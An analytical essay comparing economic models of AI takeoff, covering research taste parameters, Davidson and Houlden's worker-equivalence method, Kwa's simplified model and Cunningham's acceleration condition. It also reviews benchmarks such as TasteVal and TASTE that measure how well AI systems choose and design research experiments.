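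The same update made another change that slows takeoff. In the December model, a better training method improved the AI's taste immediately, without retraining. The updated model simulates the training run that has to come first. During that run, the laboratory still relies on the old AI's taste while it uses up the easiest discoveries.

Training time matters most when b is low. In the example with an m of 0.63, the fifth doubling of taste takes three months and the sixth about two. If a training run takes three months, the AI's taste improves in steps and can't follow that curve. A new AI might be several times better than the last, but the laboratory can't fit infinitely many steps into 41 months. The modellers found that including training time made takeoff somewhat slower overall and very fast takeoffs less likely.

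## Takeoff models that do without a taste variable

Several takeoff models have no variable for research taste, but they still need an assumption about how much more an AI contributes to research when its judgement improves. Davidson and Houlden express the improvement as extra workers. Thomas Kwa treats human-level judgement as part of the work that AI takes over. A group of economists led by Tom Cunningham looks only at the total effect of more capable AI on research.

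### Judgement as extra workers

Davidson and Houlden's model for Forethought begins when AI has fully automated AI research, and it holds the laboratory's compute fixed. Without its constants, their growth law is:

dS/dt = (L^α × C^(1−α))^λ × S^(1−β)

S is the level of software, L is cognitive labour and C is experiment compute. The exponent α sets the importance of labour relative to compute, λ allows for duplicated effort, and β sets how quickly improvements get harder to find. Because AIs do all the work, L grows in proportion to S. Progress accelerates if r is above 1, where:

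r = αλ / β

The parameter r is the number of times software doubles when the total research input so far doubles. Davidson and Houlden's median values are 0.5 for α, 0.6 for λ and 0.25 for β, which give an r of 1.2. Each doubling of software then takes about 3% less time than the last. They assume r falls steadily to zero as software approaches the limits of possible efficiency, so in the median case progress starts to slow about a sixth of the way to those limits.

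Davidson and Houlden's S is broader than software efficiency. It doubles whenever an improvement helps research as much as doubling the number of AI workers would. If a new method doubles training efficiency, a laboratory can use it to train a model with twice the effective compute. The new model may choose experiments better, write better code and make fewer mistakes. Davidson and Houlden estimate that these gains help research as much as two doublings of the workforce, or four times as many copies of the old model. Small machine-learning experiments suggested 1.7 doublings, and studies of human productivity suggested 2.5.

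To estimate r, they began with Epoch AI's finding that training efficiency in computer vision doubled 1.4 times each time the number of researchers doubled. The conversion into workers raised this to 2.8, and allowing for improvements made after a model's initial training raised it to 4. They then reduced it to 3 because experiment compute would stop growing, to 1.7 because researchers would no longer have ever-larger hardware to find new algorithms for, and to 1.2 because returns probably worsen over time.

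The table shows how the result changes with the conversion, if the other adjustments keep the same proportions.

| Doublings of the workforce that a doubling of effective compute is worth | r |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.6 |
| 1.7 | 1.0 |
| 2 (their estimate) | 1.2 |
| 2.5 | 1.5 |

Whether progress accelerates therefore depends on how much research improves as the AI gets smarter. Davidson and Houlden also estimated r from savings in the cost of running AI alone. They got 1 to 2 and concluded that acceleration would still be fairly likely. But this estimate omits the three downward adjustments that lowered their main estimate from 4 to 1.2. Applying them in proportion would reduce r to only 0.3 to 0.6.

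The AI Futures Project considers extra parallel workers an unnatural unit for such gains, and *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* describes taste as a more useful way to think about them. In Davidson and Houlden's median case, doubling the parallel workforce speeds up research by 23% (2^0.3), so doubling the speed takes 10 times as many workers. If a laboratory's taste improved by a factor of 3.7, the AI Futures Model's gap between the median researcher and the best of a thousand, it would count as having 78 times as many workers. But the exponent is uncertain, and across Davidson and Houlden's range of 0.15 to 0.6, doubling the speed takes anything from 3 to 100 times as many workers. Measured in workers, the size of an improvement in taste therefore depends on how well researchers work in parallel, which has little to do with taste.

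Some improvements in taste may not be equivalent to any number of extra workers. Davidson and Houlden assume that labour can always make up for scarce compute, but the AI Futures Model limits how much extra labour can help. In the earlier throughput example, unlimited coders raised research effort 15-fold, so no number of them could match a 20-fold improvement in taste.

Counting in workers has practical advantages, though. Historical data exist on the number of researchers and on software efficiency, but not on research taste. The unit also puts smarter, faster and more numerous AIs on one scale, along with gains, such as better teamwork, that don't fit the definition of taste. The AI Futures Project has to estimate its taste slope from other skills, which takes as much judgement as Davidson and Houlden's conversion.

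Davidson and Houlden use this method to estimate a chance of about 60% that AI makes more than three years' worth of progress in under a year, and about 20% that it makes more than ten years' worth. They warn against trusting the exact numbers.

### A larger workforce or a smarter one

Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, gives a reason to doubt that a count of workers captures intelligence. He considers a model in which AI already does research as well as a person, and the supply of AI labour is:

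L = C × A

Here C is the compute for running AI researchers and A is their computational efficiency. Doubling A doubles the number of researchers without making each one better. With the usual law of diminishing returns, growth accelerates if λ is greater than β, because the workforce then grows fast enough to outpace the increasing difficulty of research.

Ord calls this a labour explosion. He sees an advantage in not having to measure intelligence. But he regards the forecast as something of a lower bound, because AI could also work on making itself more intelligent and would presumably do both. Better research taste would be part of what this model leaves out. Davidson and Houlden go further by also converting gains in intelligence into workers.

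Adding taste wouldn't resolve Ord's other concern, the time each pass through the feedback loop takes. He shows that capability can't become infinite in a finite time unless this generation time shrinks towards zero. If each generation takes three months and successive generations multiply AI's capability by 2, 4, 8 and 16, AI is 1,024 times as capable after a year, which is extremely fast growth but still finite. Better taste could make each step larger, but training time would still limit how short a generation could be, as it does in the updated AI Futures Model.

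Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, also describe AI's contribution as a workforce that becomes larger, smarter and faster. They cite central estimates of r between 1.2 and 1.9 from three fields of AI research. If r stayed in that range and nothing else held research back, progress would become 10 times as fast within about a year and a half.

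They cite tests of research judgement as evidence that AI is getting better at research. In these tests, AI systems sometimes predicted better than experts which ideas would work, and chose better next steps. These results make full automation more plausible, but the estimates of r come from historical progress, so someone who learned that AI's judgement had doubled since last year would have no direct way to adjust the forecast of acceleration.

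### Kwa's eight-parameter model

A modeller can also treat judgement as part of the work that AI gradually takes over before a laboratory is fully automated. Kwa did this in his simplified version of the AI Futures Model, published through METR in February 2026. By his count, the original has 33 parameters and his version has 8. About six of the parameters he removed were for taste.

His model consists of two equations:

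dS/dt = (L / (1−f))^α × C^ζ × S^(1−β)

f = σ(v × (log(C × S) − log E_half))

S is software efficiency, L is human labour, C is compute and f is the share of research tasks that AI has automated. The exponents α and ζ set the returns to labour and compute. In the second equation, σ is an S-shaped curve that runs from 0 to 1. E_half is the effective compute at which AI can do half of the tasks, and v sets how quickly f rises with effective compute.

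Kwa assumes that automated tasks never hold research back. As in Davidson's simplified case, people concentrate on the tasks that remain, so when AI does 99% of the tasks, people have 100 times as much time for each of the others. The automated share never reaches 100%, and at the middle of Kwa's range for v, raising it from 50% to 99% takes about 500,000 times as much effective compute.

Neither equation has a term for the quality of the AI's decisions. Kwa sees early research taste as continuous with the planning that coding already involves, so he counts it towards f. He leaves out taste beyond human level. In the model, an AI that does a task far better than people therefore contributes no more than one that does it just well enough to replace them.

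Even so, the model predicts enormous change. Kwa's summary gives a median date of late 2032 for automating more than 99% of AI research, though a later passage in the same note gives mid-2032. The date falls after 2036 only if automation is unusually slow and returns diminish steeply. In most of his simulations, software efficiency is at least 1,000 times higher by 2035, and research output is 300 to 3,000 times higher.

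A model can forecast very large change without superhuman taste, but in Kwa's model most of the change in research output comes from compute. At the midpoints of his ranges, α is about 0.21 and ζ about 0.69. With these values, automating 99% of the tasks multiplies research output by only about 2.6 (100^0.21). Kwa assumes compute will grow 2.6-fold a year until 2029, which multiplies research output by about 1.9 each year. About 18 months of compute growth therefore has the same effect as automating 99% of the tasks. Kwa notes that compute growth affects research output more than labour does.

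Kwa's result is therefore weak evidence about a laboratory whose stock of chips has stopped growing, the case where the AI Futures Project expects taste to matter most. He presents the model as a forecast of when AI will automate research, not of how fast AI will improve afterwards. Because the model has no taste variable, its growth can't become faster than exponential unless growth in labour or compute does, so it can't produce a singularity driven by taste alone. He says takeoff could be faster than predicted if superhuman taste made AI development orders of magnitude more efficient.

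He also concludes that the AI Futures Model's results are fairly robust to simplification. This eases concern about the model's complexity, but it isn't independent confirmation of the results, because he built his simpler model from the original. He spent about 15 hours on the work and took his parameters from educated guesses, other forecasters' models and conversations.

### The economists' single link

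In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026), Cunningham, an economist at METR, and eight co-authors argue for leaving taste out of takeoff models. They think it is unclear how human researchers, AI capability and experiment compute combine to produce discoveries. A forecaster may not need to know, because it could be enough to measure how strongly research responds when AI becomes more capable. That response would reflect taste along with everything else that affects it.

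They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a single score that Epoch AI calculates from many benchmarks. In their model, progress accelerates without any growth in outside inputs if:

return to research × response of research to capability × response of capability to efficiency > 1

The return to research is the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by that of research effort. The economists estimate that efficiency and effort both roughly triple each year, so the return is 1. From data on past models, they estimate that each unit of the natural logarithm of effective compute adds about 6.5 ECI points, so a doubling adds about 4.5. The remaining term, the increase in the logarithm of research effort per additional ECI point, must therefore exceed 1/6.5, or 0.154, which the economists round to a 15% increase in research effort.

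They estimate the actual response at about 0.09. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was released in February 2025. At that time, studies had not clearly shown that AI helped engineers. More recently, Anthropic's staff reported that Claude made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain spread over 16 points is 0.087 per point (ln 4 / 16). Meeting the condition would have required about a 12-fold gain over the same period.

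If a laboratory triples its algorithmic efficiency, its AI gains about 7 ECI points. At 0.087 per point, this makes research effort 1.9 times as large, but effort would have to triple to keep up the pace. On these figures, AI speeds up research but can't sustain the growth on its own.

The estimate could be too high, because the economists think the fourfold gain is very likely too high and because labour is only one input to research, so a fourfold gain in staff productivity means a smaller gain in research effort. It could also be too low, because they expect the response to be rising, and an average over 16 points hides that. If the first eight points had made staff 1.2 times as productive and the next eight had supplied the rest of the fourfold gain, the recent figure would be 0.15, almost exactly at the threshold. In a note for METR (2026), Cunningham and his co-author Parker Whitfill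 describe the calibration as "very loose" and a first draft. They consider the effect of capability on algorithmic progress the most uncertain relationship, and that is also where taste would matter.

#### The quality parameter

The economists also suggest calculating the response of research to capability from spending. They write effective AI labour as C^γ × K, where K is the compute for running AI researchers and C is capability, defined as the exponential of the ECI. γ sets how much the quality of AIs matters relative to their number. The response is then γ times the share of research spending that goes on running AI researchers.

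They put γ at 0.15 to 0.3, based on older estimates of how far extra computation at run time can replace training. Each ECI point is then equivalent to running 16% to 35% more AIs, and a doubling of effective compute, which adds about 4.5 points, is equivalent to running 2 to 3.9 times as many. Davidson and Houlden's figure of four times is just above this range, so the two groups make similar assumptions about quality, although neither group's model has a variable for taste.

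With γ at 0.3, a laboratory would meet the condition only if it spent more than about half of its research budget on running AI researchers. With γ at 0.15, it would narrowly fail to meet the condition even if it spent the whole budget on them. The economists have no data on the actual share but think it is probably still low, although OpenAI reported that the share of its research compute used for coding by AI had grown 100-fold in six months. If the share of the budget were 10%, this method would give a response of 0.015 to 0.03, far below the estimate of 0.087.

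One possible explanation is that the estimate of γ is too low for research. The economists warn that the estimate is out of date and combines studies of different tasks and generations of models. Many attempts by a weaker AI can replace a better AI when correct answers are easy to recognise. They would work less well when someone has to judge which of 100 proposed experiments should get the chips, so γ might be higher for the parts of research that depend on taste.

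#### Taste as a possible bottleneck

The economists mention lack of taste as one reason AI might help with only part of the research, leaving human labour as the bottleneck. They also think AI may get better at measurable improvements to algorithms while remaining weak at "vision" or "taste". Progress could then accelerate on narrow tasks without producing the major breakthroughs that broader abilities require.

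A simplified version of their model shows how such an acceleration could end. Suppose that training compute is at first split equally between two processes, and that AI can improve only one of them. Even if AI reduced the compute for that process to zero, overall efficiency would only double. Lack of taste could impose this kind of limit if the other process requires good judgement about slow, expensive experiments.

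That would treat taste as something AI either has or lacks, rather than as a skill that improves by degrees. The economists list modelling research taste and vision as one direction for future work.

### Parsimony against testability

A forecaster has to guess a value for every extra parameter, and an error in the taste slope can change the forecast greatly. In the earlier example, halving the slope lengthened one stage of takeoff from 5 years to 94. Someone who distrusts a forecast this sensitive to one estimate has good reason to prefer Kwa's eight-parameter model or the economists' three-term one.

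But the uncertainty remains when the variable is left out. Davidson and Houlden's forecast changes from acceleration to slowdown if their conversion into workers is too generous, and the economists' γ determines whether any level of spending on AI researchers could be enough. Kwa avoids the problem only by not forecasting what happens once AI's judgement exceeds people's. His simplification seems reasonable for the years before that, while compute grows quickly.

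A separate taste parameter also gives researchers something specific to measure. Because Jaffe and Sherburn tested taste separately from coding, they could substitute their result directly into the AI Futures Model. To use the same result in Davidson and Houlden's model, a forecaster would first have to decide how many workers it was equivalent to.

Researchers can also test a combined measure. The economists propose a randomised trial of how much productivity increases with AI capability. In a real laboratory, such a trial would capture the choice of research problems, which Jaffe and Sherburn's test leaves out. But if productivity increased only slightly, researchers couldn't tell whether the cause was poor judgement or too few chips. This matters for forecasts because a laboratory can buy more chips, but doing so might not fix poor judgement.

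Forecasters would normally choose between a simple model and a detailed one by checking which better predicts past data. Kwa thinks this is probably infeasible here, because AI automated very little AI research before 2025. Until there is a longer record, testing individual parameters is among the few ways to find out which model is wrong. This favours a separate variable for taste, as long as the tests measure the skill that the model's parameter represents.

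## What tests of AI research taste have found

In October 2026, Jaffe and Sherburn, of P-Zero Research, published TasteVal, the most direct measurement so far of the skill that the taste variable represents. The best AI system they tested needed less than half as much experiment compute as human experts to reach the same results. But systems of the same generation did much worse, sometimes no better than guessing, on tests where they had to judge research proposals or choose their own questions.

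### How TasteVal separates taste from coding

TasteVal divides research between two AIs. The Researcher, the model under test, describes experiments in words and interprets the results. The Coder, always Anthropic's Opus 4.8, writes the code, runs the experiment and reports what happened. Two more AIs check the messages that the Researcher and Coder send each other. One rejects any description that contains code or leaves research decisions to the Coder, and the other sends back any report in which the Coder suggests what to try next.

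Jaffe and Sherburn keep the eight tasks secret so that the solutions don't end up in training data, but they published a similar task they had decided not to use. In it, the Researcher chooses 500 million tokens of training text from about 5 billion tokens of unfiltered web pages in nine languages. The Coder trains a small language model on the selection, and the score is the model's average prediction error across the languages. The pool contains 1.47 billion tokens of Mandarin but only 12 million of Zulu, so giving each language an equal share would mean using all the Zulu text between four and five times. The Researcher has to find out whether that is worthwhile and which pages to throw away.

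Each run gets 40 hours of computing on a single H100, one of Nvidia's chips for training AI, and must finish within 120 hours of starting. The Researcher's own thinking doesn't count towards the 40 hours. After each submission, the Researcher learns its score on one set of data, but its final score comes from another set that it never sees.

Twenty-four human experts worked under the same conditions, with the same Coder and at least two people on each task. They had recently worked at organisations such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford, and each was paid to study the relevant literature for 4 to 16 hours beforehand. They could not use AI to design experiments or interpret results. The expert baseline is the best human attempt at each task, so it is a higher standard than the average expert's performance.

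### The compute multiplier

The compute multiplier compares how much computing time two researchers need to reach the same score. Since two runs rarely end with the same score, Jaffe and Sherburn compare them at the weaker run's final score. If the expert finishes a task with a score of 1 after 40 hours of computing, and a model reaches that score after 20 hours, the model's multiplier is 40/20, or 2. If another model ends its 40 hours with a score of 0.6, which the expert reached after 5 hours, its multiplier is 5/40, or 0.125.

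A model's overall result is the geometric mean of its multipliers, so multipliers of 4 and 0.25 on two tasks average to 1. Comparison with experts is uninformative for models far from the human level, because every model that does worse than the expert's first submission gets the same multiplier. Jaffe and Sherburn therefore compare old models with GPT-4 and the newest ones with Opus 5.0, then convert the results to the human scale.

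The table shows some of the results for 20 models. The last column gives the score after the whole budget is used, on a scale where a deliberately weak solution scores 0 and the expert baseline scores 1.

| Model | Compute multiplier | 95% interval | Final score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.03 | 0.01 to 0.08 | 0.22 |
| o1 | 0.07 | 0.03 to 0.14 | 0.22 |
| GPT-5 | 0.12 | 0.06 to 0.21 | 0.53 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.28 | 0.16 to 0.54 | 0.70 |
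| Opus 4.8 | 0.84 | 0.45 to 1.78 | 1.01 |
| Opus 5.0 | 1.29 | 0.69 to 2.33 | 1.11 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 1.60 | 0.77 to 3.02 | 1.13 |
| Fable 5.1 | 1.72 | 0.75 to 3.70 | 1.09 |
| Opus 5.5 | 2.30 | 1.15 to 4.37 | 1.14 |

Of the models in the table, only Opus 5.5 clearly beats the experts. The intervals are wide because there are only eight tasks and results vary greatly between them. But the errors tend to go in the same direction across models, so Jaffe and Sherburn trust the trend more than any single figure.

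That trend steepened sharply in December 2025. Until then, the multiplier of the leading models doubled every 14.0 months. Since the release of GPT-5.2 that month, it has doubled every 3.0 months, with a 95% interval of 1.7 to 5.0. Taste by this measure would improve 1.8-fold in a year at the old rate and 16-fold at the new one. The change is fairly robust, since 82% of resampled datasets still showed it when Jaffe and Sherburn left out the two newest models.

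Separating the Researcher from the Coder doesn't seem to have distorted the results. When Opus 4.8 did both jobs, its multiplier was 0.80, compared with 0.84 when it worked through the Coder. Opus 5.0's multiplier rose with the amount of thinking it did, from 0.58 at its lowest effort setting to 0.97 at medium and 1.29 at the highest.

A run by Opus 5.5 cost $282 on average, including the chip, while a run by a human expert cost $9,123. If a laboratory spent as much on the AI as on the expert, the AI might get much better results.

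### Why final scores show no acceleration

Final scores have improved more steadily, doubling every 14.6 months since 2023. Jaffe and Sherburn found no statistically significant change in this rate, although the interval for the doubling time is also wide, from 8.4 to 29.8 months.

Diminishing returns probably explain much of the difference. An expert's score rises quickly in the first few hours and slowly later, so a small difference in score near the end of a run represents many hours of computing. This table uses invented figures to show the effect.

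| Model's final score | Time the expert took to reach it | Model's compute multiplier |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 2 hours | 0.05 |
| 0.6 | 5 hours | 0.125 |
| 0.9 | 20 hours | 0.5 |
| 1.0 | 40 hours | 1 |

Raising the final score from 0.3 to 0.6 increases the multiplier by a factor of 2.5, and raising it from 0.6 to 0.9 increases the multiplier by a further factor of 4. If models' scores improved at a constant rate, the multiplier would therefore grow faster and faster as they approached the expert's level.

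The real results follow this pattern. Between o1 and GPT-5, the final score rose 2.4-fold and the multiplier 1.7-fold. Between GPT-5 and Opus 5.5, the final score rose 2.2-fold, but the multiplier rose 19-fold. The bend remained when Jaffe and Sherburn changed which reference they compared the models with, but this doesn't rule out the explanation, since any reference run that improves more and more slowly would have the same effect.

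The compute multiplier is closer than the final score to taste as the term is used in the AI Futures Model, which is the value of each experiment. A laboratory that gets the same result from half the compute can use the other half for something else, whereas a 14% better score might be worth a great deal or almost nothing outside its task. The bend in the multiplier may reflect the shape of the learning curve, but it still represents a real saving in compute.

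The two scales differ, however, because in the AI Futures Model a saving in compute has less effect than an equal gain in taste. With the values used earlier for the throughput formula, Opus 5.5's multiplier of 2.30 corresponds to 1.4 to 1.7 times the experts' taste.

### How the models got their results

Jaffe and Sherburn found no newly invented methods in 540 final submissions from 18 models, or in about 1,600 individual experiments from the most successful runs, including failed experiments. They had another AI search the literature and classify the submissions. A submission counted as tuned if it followed a known recipe, composed if it combined published parts, modified if it changed the structure of at least one part, and invented if at least one part didn't exist in the literature.

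The human experts didn't invent anything either. Their submissions were 20% tuned, 72% composed and 8% modified. The result therefore shows that people can do well in 40 hours on one chip without originality, not that they are more original than AI. It still matters for the forecast, because the models' rapid progress so far has come from tuning and adapting known methods and may slow down if further progress requires new ideas.

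METR also tested six models on a problem where the easy gains were gone. It asked them to speed up the training of a small language model, a public challenge in which volunteers had already cut the time from about 45 minutes to under two. According to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric to calculate exactly when AI agents become...*, Opus 4.8 achieved a further improvement of about 1.5% and GPT-5.5 about 1%, with up to $10,000 per run. METR very roughly estimated that people pay $2,500 for each 1%. The challenge's maintainer thought about 70% of the AI's ideas were usable but many weren't very original. This test mixes taste with coding, and Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 are both older than Opus 5.5. Still, Opus 4.8 nearly matched the experts on TasteVal's fresh problems, so its modest result here suggests that an AI's advantage depends on how thoroughly people have already searched for improvements.

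Models can also beat the experts overall while being worse at part of the job. The strongest human researchers first measured how much results vary by chance between identical experiments, and later ignored any improvement smaller than that. Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment to check for this variation. The experts usually changed one thing at a time and proposed about 49 experiments per run, whereas Fable 5.1 proposed 24 and bundled several training runs into each.

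Models are slowly getting better at predicting experimental results. Jaffe and Sherburn asked them to predict the scores of 1,173 experiments from earlier runs. A forecaster that always repeats the previous score has an error of 0.61 on their scale, and random variation makes an error below about 0.21 impossible. The models have closed about half of that gap, and on the current trend they would not close 90% of it until 2030. If prediction is an important part of taste, the rapid rise in the multiplier must come mostly from other parts.

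#### Hiding the scoring rule

Most frontier research has no official score for judging whether an idea worked. Jaffe and Sherburn therefore changed four of the tasks so that the Researcher knew a hidden score existed but not how it was calculated. Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54, and the older Opus 4.5's fell from 0.14 to 0.057.

Withholding the rule roughly halved both multipliers, but with only four tasks, neither drop is statistically significant. The comparison is also unfair to the models because the experts' baseline comes from the version with a visible score. Both models built their own test sets to make up for the missing score. Opus 5.0 often looked for public data that resembled the hidden data it expected, while Opus 4.5 mostly reused its training data, which often predicted the hidden score poorly.

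The two models lost a similar proportion, so the result is not evidence that taste improves more slowly on messy problems, but two models are too few to rule this out.

### What the results do to takeoff forecasts

Takeoff models need an estimate of how fast taste improves as AI becomes more generally capable, so Jaffe and Sherburn compared each AI model's multiplier with its score on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). The trend again steepened at GPT-5.2. The multiplier doubled every 15.7 ECI points before that model and has doubled every 4.6 points since (95% interval 3.1 to 8.8).

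They then put the newer rate into the AI Futures Model, using Kokotajlo's parameters from August 2026, which imply a doubling about every 8 points. The share of simulations with a taste-only singularity, in which better taste alone makes progress accelerate, rose from 51% to 88%. The median date for superintelligence moved from mid-2030 to late 2028, and the chance of reaching it before 2030 rose from 46% to 69%.

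The table also converts the results into the model's taste slope, m, and the ratio of successive doubling times, b. The conversion uses the economists' estimate that doubling effective compute adds about 4.5 ECI points. It raises the compute multiplier to the power 0.65 to allow for diminishing returns to compute, and assumes a β of 0.315.

| Rate of improvement | ECI points per doubling of the multiplier | Implied m | Implied b |
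|---|---|---|---|
| Before GPT-5.2 | 15.7 | 0.19 | 1.62 |
| Since GPT-5.2 | 4.6 | 0.64 | 0.70 |
| Since GPT-5.2, slow end of the interval | 8.8 | 0.33 | 0.96 |
| Since GPT-5.2, fast end of the interval | 3.1 | 0.94 | 0.63 |
| Since GPT-5.2, if half of taste doesn't improve | 9.2 | 0.32 | 0.99 |

As a check, applying the same conversion to Kokotajlo's slope of about 0.38 gives a doubling every 7.7 points, close to the 8 points that Jaffe and Sherburn use for his estimate.

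The modellers' original median for m was 0.25. Test results from before December 2025 imply a somewhat lower value, and results since then imply a value more than twice as high. A b of 0.70 is also about the median of the *AI 2027* takeoff model, which had looked too fast in light of the new model. The forecast therefore depends heavily on whether the trend over the last year or the longer trend is the better guide.

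Jaffe and Sherburn call these figures naive extrapolations, not forecasts. The figures depend on the recent rate continuing for years, although that rate was estimated from less than a year of model releases. They also depend on the rate carrying over from small tasks with quick, clear scores to frontier research, where experiments are much larger and many run at once.

Their most important assumption is that the parts of taste they didn't measure, especially the choice of problems, improve as fast as the parts they did. The last row of the table shows what happens if, instead, choosing problems contributes as much to taste as choosing experiments and AI doesn't get any better at it. Taste then improves at half the rate, and b is almost exactly 1, the boundary between acceleration and slowdown.

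Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, who work on the AI Futures Model, supported the design of TasteVal. This helps explain why it measures a quantity their model can use, but it also means the test isn't fully independent of the forecasts it supports.

#### Cunningham's condition

Jaffe and Sherburn also applied their result to the model by Cunningham and his co-authors. Its threshold for self-sustaining progress is a response of 0.154 per ECI point, and the economists put the actual response at about 0.09. They count only the effect of AI workers doing more research with the compute they run on. Better taste adds a second effect, because it makes experiment compute more productive. A doubling every 4.6 points is worth 0.151 per point (ln 2 / 4.6). Each effect counts in proportion to its share of research spending:

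response = 0.151 × share spent on experiments + γ × share spent on AI researchers

The middle of the economists' range for γ, the return to the quality of AI researchers, is 0.225. At that value, a fully automated laboratory that divides its spending equally between the two has a response of 0.19, well above the threshold. Without the contribution of taste, the response would be 0.11. Jaffe and Sherburn find that the condition holds for almost any division of spending as long as γ is above about 0.21.

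The result changes if people still do some of the work. If a laboratory spends a third of its budget on human researchers, a third on experiments and a third on AI researchers, the response is 0.13. Even with γ at 0.3, the top of the range, the response is 0.15, just short of the threshold. The calculation also assumes that γ doesn't already include the benefit of better-chosen experiments. If it does, the calculation counts taste twice.

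### Judging research proposals

AI systems have done much worse at judging proposals than at designing experiments. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026), a test from Anthropic, measured how often models agree with experienced researchers about which of two AI safety research proposals is better.

Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals, and ten safety researchers scored them from 1 to 5. Four researchers read each proposal, discussed their disagreements in pairs and then revised their scores. Before discussion, two researchers comparing the same two proposals preferred the same one only 53% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. They disagreed because they had misread proposals, expected different things from the same techniques, or weighed importance and feasibility differently.

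To get reliable answers, Baig and colleagues kept only pairs on which a researcher felt strongly confident after discussion and had scored the proposals at least two points apart. This left 92 pairs. They estimate that other researchers agree with these answers 77% of the time. A stricter comparison gives 83%, but covers only 50 of the pairs.

Anthropic's Fable 5 agreed with the answers 60% of the time, narrowly better than chance. Every other model scored within the range that guessing could produce. Fable 5's score rose with longer reasoning, from 48% at its lowest effort setting to 60% at its highest.

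Part of the failure comes from models giving too much weight to how well a proposal answered its question, such as how to anticipate new kinds of attack. Both the researchers and the models were told not to focus on this. Baig and colleagues found that Fable 5 agreed with the researchers on 69% of the 74 pairs in which the two proposals answered different questions. Its overall score of 60% therefore implies that it agreed on only about 23% of the 18 pairs that shared a question, far worse than guessing. When they hid the question, models improved by 17 percentage points on those pairs. A model can thus score near 50% overall and still have some real judgement, though 18 pairs are too few to say how much.

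*TastyBench*, from December 2025, measured taste by citations instead of expert opinion. It asked models to compare short descriptions of 38 papers on reinforcement learning, a method of training AI by reward, and predict which would gather citations fastest. Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1 all did poorly, whichever instructions they received. This is weak evidence about taste because citations partly reflect an author's fame, the test included only papers successful enough to be published and cited, and nobody measured whether people could do better. All three models also predate the bend in TasteVal's trend.

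*rTaste* (Kanke, 2026) summarises two earlier studies by Si, Yang and Hashimoto, from 2024 and 2025, which showed why opinions about research proposals can mislead. In a blind comparison, expert reviewers rated ideas from language models as more novel than ideas from human researchers, but the models' advantage disappeared when researchers carried out the ideas. Wen and colleagues (2025) tested whether models could predict the results of AI research, and later studies found that models can often tell which of two published ideas will do better on a benchmark. The models in the early studies are too old to show what current ones can do, but the gap between how good an idea looks and how well it works remains relevant.

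### Choosing what to study

TasteVal gives the Researcher a problem, so it can't show whether AI would choose a good one. Kanke came closer to testing this by giving six models seven recent papers on language processing and asking each model to propose five small experiments inspired by each paper. The models also predicted the results and ranked their proposals. A separate AI then tried to run all 415 experiments, including the ones ranked last.

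AI judges considered 194 of the experiments sound, valuable and new. Only 73 of these went beyond the original paper in a way that other researchers wouldn't easily have thought of, and about 5% of all the experiments opened a new direction. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol proposed two-thirds of the experiments that went beyond the paper in an unobvious way, so current models differ considerably in this respect.

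The models were worse at choosing between their own ideas. A model's top choice was also the judges' top choice in 38% of cases, compared with 20% for a random choice. But picking the experiment the model had written down first worked about as well, and models often ranked that one highest. Kanke had no human researchers for comparison, and AI did all the judging, so the study can't show whether people would choose better.

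*Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?* (Hall and Myers, 2026) compared AI with a leading human researcher, though in political science rather than AI research. Nineteen models proposed studies of American politics. Human and AI graders compared the proposals with condensed versions of published papers by the political economist James Snyder, without knowing which was which. GPT-4's research designs beat Snyder's only 9% of the time, but designs from almost all the leading models released in 2026 beat his more often than not. The research questions these newer models chose still mostly lost to his.

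This result matches the difference between TasteVal and the tests of judgement, and suggests that AI's skill at designing studies has improved faster than its choice of questions. But the human graders did not consistently agree on which questions were better, and Hall and Myers wonder whether there is any objective quality for an AI to learn. They also cite TasteVal as evidence that AI's ability to direct its own research doubles every three months, a stronger claim than a test with fixed problems can support.

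AI systems may also have their own research preferences. In *Eliciting Research Taste in LLMs through Future Research Direction Choice*, Trehan and Chopra (2026) gave models a research goal and the results so far, and asked them to choose what to do next. The models' choices often differed consistently from the directions the human authors had proposed, and different models shared some of these preferences. Trehan and Chopra don't assume that the human authors were right, so the differences aren't necessarily mistakes. But if models share preferences, a laboratory that replaces its researchers with several different AIs might still try a narrower range of ideas.

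The least favourable evidence comes from whole research projects. In *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, Peter Kirgis, Andrew Schwartz, Stephan Rabanser and others gave AI agents the main questions of two unpublished papers, with six days and thousands of dollars to work on them. The researchers who wrote those papers reviewed the agents' work and clearly rejected both results. The agents proposed some directions that impressed the reviewers, but quickly dropped them after trying them on poor or artificial data. They abandoned their most ambitious aims within a day, never fundamentally changed course afterwards and left more than half of their budget for AI use unspent. Two projects are a very small sample, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers. But the agents failed partly because they made poor decisions about when to give up, and every broad definition of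 taste includes that skill.

### How models can beat experts on one test and fail another

Opus 5 did about as well as the best human experts at designing experiments on TasteVal, but no better than chance on the safety-proposal test, which involved predicting which proposals safety researchers would prefer. Because the same model took both tests, the difference can't be explained by one test using newer models.

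The tests use different standards of success. In TasteVal, an experiment succeeds if it improves the score. In the test by Baig and colleagues, the right answer is the one a researcher preferred, so a model with better judgement than the researchers would lose marks whenever it disagreed with them. This is unlikely to fully explain the models' low scores, since their answers also show biases that are clearly faults, such as changing their preferences when the order of the proposals changes. Still, a low score on this test doesn't prove that a model would choose unproductive research.

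Feedback also makes a large difference. A model in TasteVal proposes more than 20 experiments and sees the result of each before designing the next, so it can recover from a bad guess, while someone comparing two proposals gets one attempt and no results. The models in Kanke's study likewise had to rank their experiments before seeing any results, and their rankings added little. Current AI systems may be better at learning from a sequence of experiments than at judging in advance which one is worth running. A laboratory can work around this weakness by trying many options when experiments are small, but not when a single experiment occupies thousands of chips for a month.

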